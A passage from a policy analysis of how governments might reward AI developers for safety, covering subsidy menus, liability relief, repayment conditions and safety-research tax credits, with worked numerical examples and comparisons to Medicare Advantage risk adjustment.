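The problem persists. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that the government will spend 14%, or $76 billion, more on private plans' members in 2026 than it would have spent on them in ordinary Medicare. In its press release, MedPAC attributes about 11 percentage points to selection and about 4 to insurers recording more diagnoses, which raises their members' risk scores. Insurers spend much of the money on extra benefits for members. A revised formula has reduced the effect of the extra diagnoses, and a year earlier MedPAC had put the total gap at 20%. In the Netherlands, where the government also adjusts payments to insurers for their members' health, van Kleef, van Vliet and Oskam (2023) report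 strong signs in *Risk Adjustment in Health Insurance Markets* that insurers still try to attract healthy people.

AI developers could exploit a reward formula in two ways. If a state paid a larger rebate for models with advanced hacking skills, because such models usually cost more to make safe, developers would enrol the ones that happened to be cheap to make safe. They would also have a reason to exaggerate how dangerous their models were.

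### Letting firms choose from a menu

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed a different solution in *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993). The regulator offers several contracts and learns about each firm from the one it picks. A firm that can cut costs easily will choose a contract that lets it keep whatever it saves, while a firm that cannot will choose one that covers more of its costs.

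The levy example becomes a menu with two options if the state adds a partial standard. Meeting it would cost B $15 million and C $50 million, and C would avoid $180 million of harm instead of $300 million. The state offers $75 million for meeting the full standard and $50 million for the partial one.

| Firm | Gain from the full standard | Gain from the partial standard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
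| A | $75m − $5m = $70m | $50m − $5m = $45m | Full |
| B | $75m − $40m = $35m | $50m − $15m = $35m | Full (if it breaks the tie that way) |
| C | $75m − $150m = −$75m | $50m − $50m = $0 | Partial |

Society loses $5 million on A and gains $80 million from B and $130 million from C. Raising the $200 million for the rebates costs $30 million, so the net gain is $175 million. That is $17.5 million more than when every firm gets $150 million, and the state does not need to know which firm is which.

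The state has to pay B more than the $40 million it needs to meet the full standard. B could take the partial option and keep $35 million, so the full option must leave it at least as much. C also does less than it should. Moving it to the full standard would be worth another $20 million to society, before the cost of raising the rebate. The state could pay C enough to do more, but any offer that attracts C to a stricter standard also attracts A and B.

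Under a menu, A still collects $75 million for no change, because the menu sorts firms by how much the standard costs them, and it costs A least. The state also needs a good idea of the range of firms' costs, even if it doesn't know each firm's cost. If it set the partial rebate at $45 million, C would leave and society would lose most of the benefit. Firms must also trust the state not to use what it learns against them. By choosing the full standard, B reveals that it can change cheaply. If it expects a smaller rebate next time as a result, it may choose the partial standard to hide this. Einav and colleagues mention this ratchet effect, and a concern about fairness, as objections to any scheme that pays good performers less.

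Einav and colleagues decided not to explore menus for hospitals, which differed mainly in their starting points, because they expected better prices to achieve more. A menu would be more useful in AI safety if developers' costs of improving differ greatly. For a time in 2026, California's SB 813 had two tiers of voluntary standards, which could have worked as a menu if each tier had carried its own reward.

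### Conditions that limit payments for no change

The most direct way to stop rewarding A for changing nothing is to require more than A already does. If a stricter standard made A spend $20 million and avoid $60 million of harm, society's $5 million loss on A would become a $40 million gain. But if the stricter standard also raised C's costs from $150 million to $180 million, C would reject a $150 million rebate, and society would lose the $150 million gain from C. A standard above the best current practice is therefore a good choice when most firms are already close to that practice, but a bad one when the main danger comes from firms far behind.

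The state could also pay only after verifying an improvement, but luck can look like improvement. Suppose a developer is equally likely to have three or five incidents in any year, whatever it does, and the state pays $10 million for each incident fewer than the year before. The count falls from five to three in a quarter of years, so the developer collects an average of $5 million a year without improving anything. Charging it at the same rate when incidents rise would cancel this out, but a firm can leave a voluntary scheme that starts to cost it money. Averaging incidents over several years reduces the effect of luck but delays payment. The state could also pay for changes that don't depend on luck, such as a new testing team, though these may improve safety less than officials hope.

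A cap on the reward per firm limits how much a state can waste on any one of them. It also excludes firms for which change is expensive. With a $50 million cap, A and B would join and C would not, as in the original result. A cap on the total budget can be worse if the state pays whoever applies first, because A has only paperwork to do and can apply on the first day, while B is still rebuilding its systems.

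An expiry date limits how long firms are paid for a practice that has become normal. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would end its tax credit after ten years unless Congress renewed it. The group wants companies to have time to plan and legislators to review the results. But a practice that only careful developers follow in the first year could be universal by the third, and the state would then pay for it for another seven. A shorter period, with a stricter standard at each renewal, would waste less money, although developers might invest less in anything that takes years to pay off.

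*Racing to Safety* (2026), by the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes taking back tax benefits from developers that turn out to be unsafe, which would make the benefits worth less to riskier firms. If a developer had to repay a $50 million benefit after a serious failure, its expected repayment would be $0.5 million if the chance of failure were 1%, and $10 million if it were 20%. A liability shield, by contrast, is usually worth most to risky firms. But a firm that was already safe would still keep its reward for changing nothing. Repayment also gives developers another reason to hide failures, so the law would need to require less repayment from those that report promptly.

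### The case for paying early movers anyway

So far, money paid to A has counted as waste. But if early movers never get anything, other firms learn to wait. Suppose a safety programme would cost a developer $40 million and bring in $45 million of business from cautious customers. The developer would start today and make $5 million. But if it sees an even chance that the state will offer $50 million next year to firms that have not started yet, waiting is worth $25 million on average and costs at most $5 million, so it waits. The public bears the extra risk in the meantime, even if the state never offers the money.

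Legislators can remove part of this incentive by promising early in the debate that anyone who acts from that day on will qualify for the scheme they pass. The promise doesn't reward anything firms had already done, but it comes too late to influence firms that were waiting before the debate began. A small payment to firms that had already acted may be worthwhile to discourage such waiting in future. Paying A $10 million would cost society $6.5 million, including what A spends on proof, and would be worth it if it persuaded even one firm like B not to hold back next time. The argument is stronger in AI than in most industries because legislators will probably revise the rules many times, which gives firms more chances to learn from how the state treated others.

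Competition also affects which firm should be subsidised. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a theoretical study of developers in a race, finds that subsidising a careful developer is usually better when its rival thinks there is almost no risk of disaster. When the two differ only moderately in their concern about safety, the answer is less clear, and subsidising the rival is sometimes better.

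None of this justifies rewarding A as much as C. The state could also ask early movers for something new, such as publishing their safety tests or letting smaller developers use them. A would then provide something useful in return for the reward, even though its own conduct stayed the same.

### Limiting the windfall from liability relief

The legislature sets the reward from liability relief by choosing how much liability the relief covers. Suppose that each year a developer faces a 10% chance of a $50 million claim and a 1% chance of a $2 billion claim, and would lose half of such cases. It would expect to pay $12.5 million a year.

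| Relief | What it saves the developer each year |
|---|---|
| Full immunity | $12.5m |
| Developer pays at most $500m per incident | $7.5m |
| Immunity only for incidents of up to $500m | $2.5m |
| Court considers an audit, which cuts the chance of losing from 50% to 48% | $0.5m |

The second and third rows both set a cap of $500 million, but the two caps have opposite effects. A cap on what the developer pays protects it only in the largest disasters, which weakens its incentive to prevent them, while a cap on which incidents the immunity covers leaves it fully liable for those disasters. The second kind is much safer, and Ball's milder proposal for certified developers used it.

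Excluding recklessness from the immunity reduces the reward most for careless firms. Suppose a careful developer expects to pay $10 million a year in damages, $1 million of it for conduct that a court would call reckless, and a careless one expects to pay $50 million, $30 million of it for such conduct. Immunity with this exclusion saves the careful developer $9 million and the careless one $20 million. The careless developer gains about twice as much as the careful one, instead of five times as much without the exclusion. Excluding gross negligence as well would narrow the gap further, because more of the careless developer's damages probably come from serious lapses.

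If an audit counts as evidence in court, as under SB 813, the state needs no baseline. A court decides after the harm, when it can see what the developer did, and it asks whether the developer took reasonable care instead of whether it improved. Arbel expects safety incentives to help establish what counts as reasonable care in negligence law. If they do, judges will give less weight to audits against old methods as practice improves, and the standard will rise without a new statute. But this depends on cases reaching court, which may take years. The reward is also small, though a legislature could reasonably accept that until it knows whether the audits improve safety.

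### A tax credit for safety research

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's main proposal is a tax credit for AI safety research, modelled on the credit for rare-disease drugs in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Arbel points out that drug companies already had plenty of money, as leading AI developers do, and that the credit worked by changing where they spent the next dollar. Hundreds of drugs for rare diseases won approval in the following decades, but this doesn't show how many were developed because of the credit. Companies would have developed some anyway, and the Act also gave them seven years of exclusive sales.

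The same question applies to a credit for safety research. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. Arbel adds that OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave the team 1% to 2%. If developers spend so little on safety now, a credit would pay them little for research they would have done anyway. But developers that have chosen to spend so little might not respond much to a credit.

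How much of the reward goes to unchanged spending depends heavily on the formula. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* explains a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation under which a developer qualifies for a 25% credit only if its safety spending exceeds the previous year's. Haykel says this ensures that the credit encourages new investment, but the worked example applies the 25% to all $40 million of the developer's safety spending. One version of the existing American research credit pays 14% of a company's research spending above half its average for the previous three years. The table compares these formulas for a developer that has spent $40 million a year on safety.

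| Formula | Credit if spending stays at $40m | Credit if spending rises to $50m |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of all spending | $10m | $12.5m |
| 25% of all spending, if it exceeds last year's | $0 | $12.5m |
| 25% of the increase since last year | $0 | $2.5m |
| 14% of spending above half the three-year average | $2.8m | $4.2m |

Under Haykel's version, a developer that raised its spending from $40 million to $40.1 million would receive just over $10 million for an extra $100,000 of research. One that cut its spending from $60 million to $50 million would get nothing, although it would still do more research than the first. Paying only for the increase avoids both results but brings back the ratchet. The existing research credit is a compromise. An extra dollar earns 14 cents now and costs 7 cents over the next three years, so about half of the incentive remains, but companies that change nothing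 receive a steady payment.

If a developer's research budget doubles and safety's share stays the same, its safety spending doubles. Every formula in the table would also count this as an improvement, even though it would have happened without a credit. A better test might be whether safety's share of the research budget has risen. The definition of safety research would then matter even more, because a developer could raise the share just by relabelling some of its projects as safety research.

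It's already hard to tell safety research from work on capability. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, but it also makes the model easier to sell. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so better scores don't prove that a developer did any safety research. Americans for Responsible Innovation list eight kinds of research that would qualify, including protection against unauthorised access and research on how people and AI work together. A developer would pay for much of this anyway, to protect its secrets and improve its products.

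A developer could claim a safety subsidy without changing its work by describing existing capability research as safety research. If it did that for $400 million of work, a 25% credit on all spending would bring it $100 million. Arbel argues that developers already have all the incentive they need to work on capability, so designing elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational. That argument doesn't address relabelling, which requires no diversion of money. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* suggests that developers take research credits seriously. OpenAI has asked the Treasury to change a rule on which rented computers qualify. The rule exists partly to stop companies from renting their own computers back to themselves to claim the credit.

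Eyal-Cohen and Arbel plan for audits and outside attestation. In a review of their 2025 draft, the tax scholar Narotzki reports that they would begin with broad but verifiable categories of spending and refine them as the field matures. Narotzki also warns that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge technical claims. Broad categories make this problem worse because they cover more of what developers already do. It would be safer to start with a short list of eligible spending and add to it.

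Americans for Responsible Innovation would also make developers publish the research for which they claim the credit. This is probably the most useful condition in either proposal. Outside researchers could see whether the work had anything to do with safety. If a developer would have done the research anyway but kept it secret, the public would at least get the results for its money. The exception for security-sensitive findings is necessary, but a developer could use it to claim the credit for work that outsiders can't check.

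The group's conditions also include a public plan for handling dangerous abilities, but this condition would now achieve very little because state laws have begun to require such plans from large developers.

Arbel also suggests a credit for customers, worth perhaps 10% of what they spend on certified AI services. If certified developers already had 80% of a $50 billion market, the state would pay $4 billion a year to customers who had not changed suppliers. Most of the benefit would come from uncertified developers trying to win those customers, and paying the developers directly would cost the state much less.

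Payments to outside evaluators may be the easiest safety spending to verify, because there is an invoice and somebody else did the work. They are also the safety spending that the law is most likely to require already. For example, a tax credit that covered the audits Illinois will require from 2028 would pay large developers for obeying state law.
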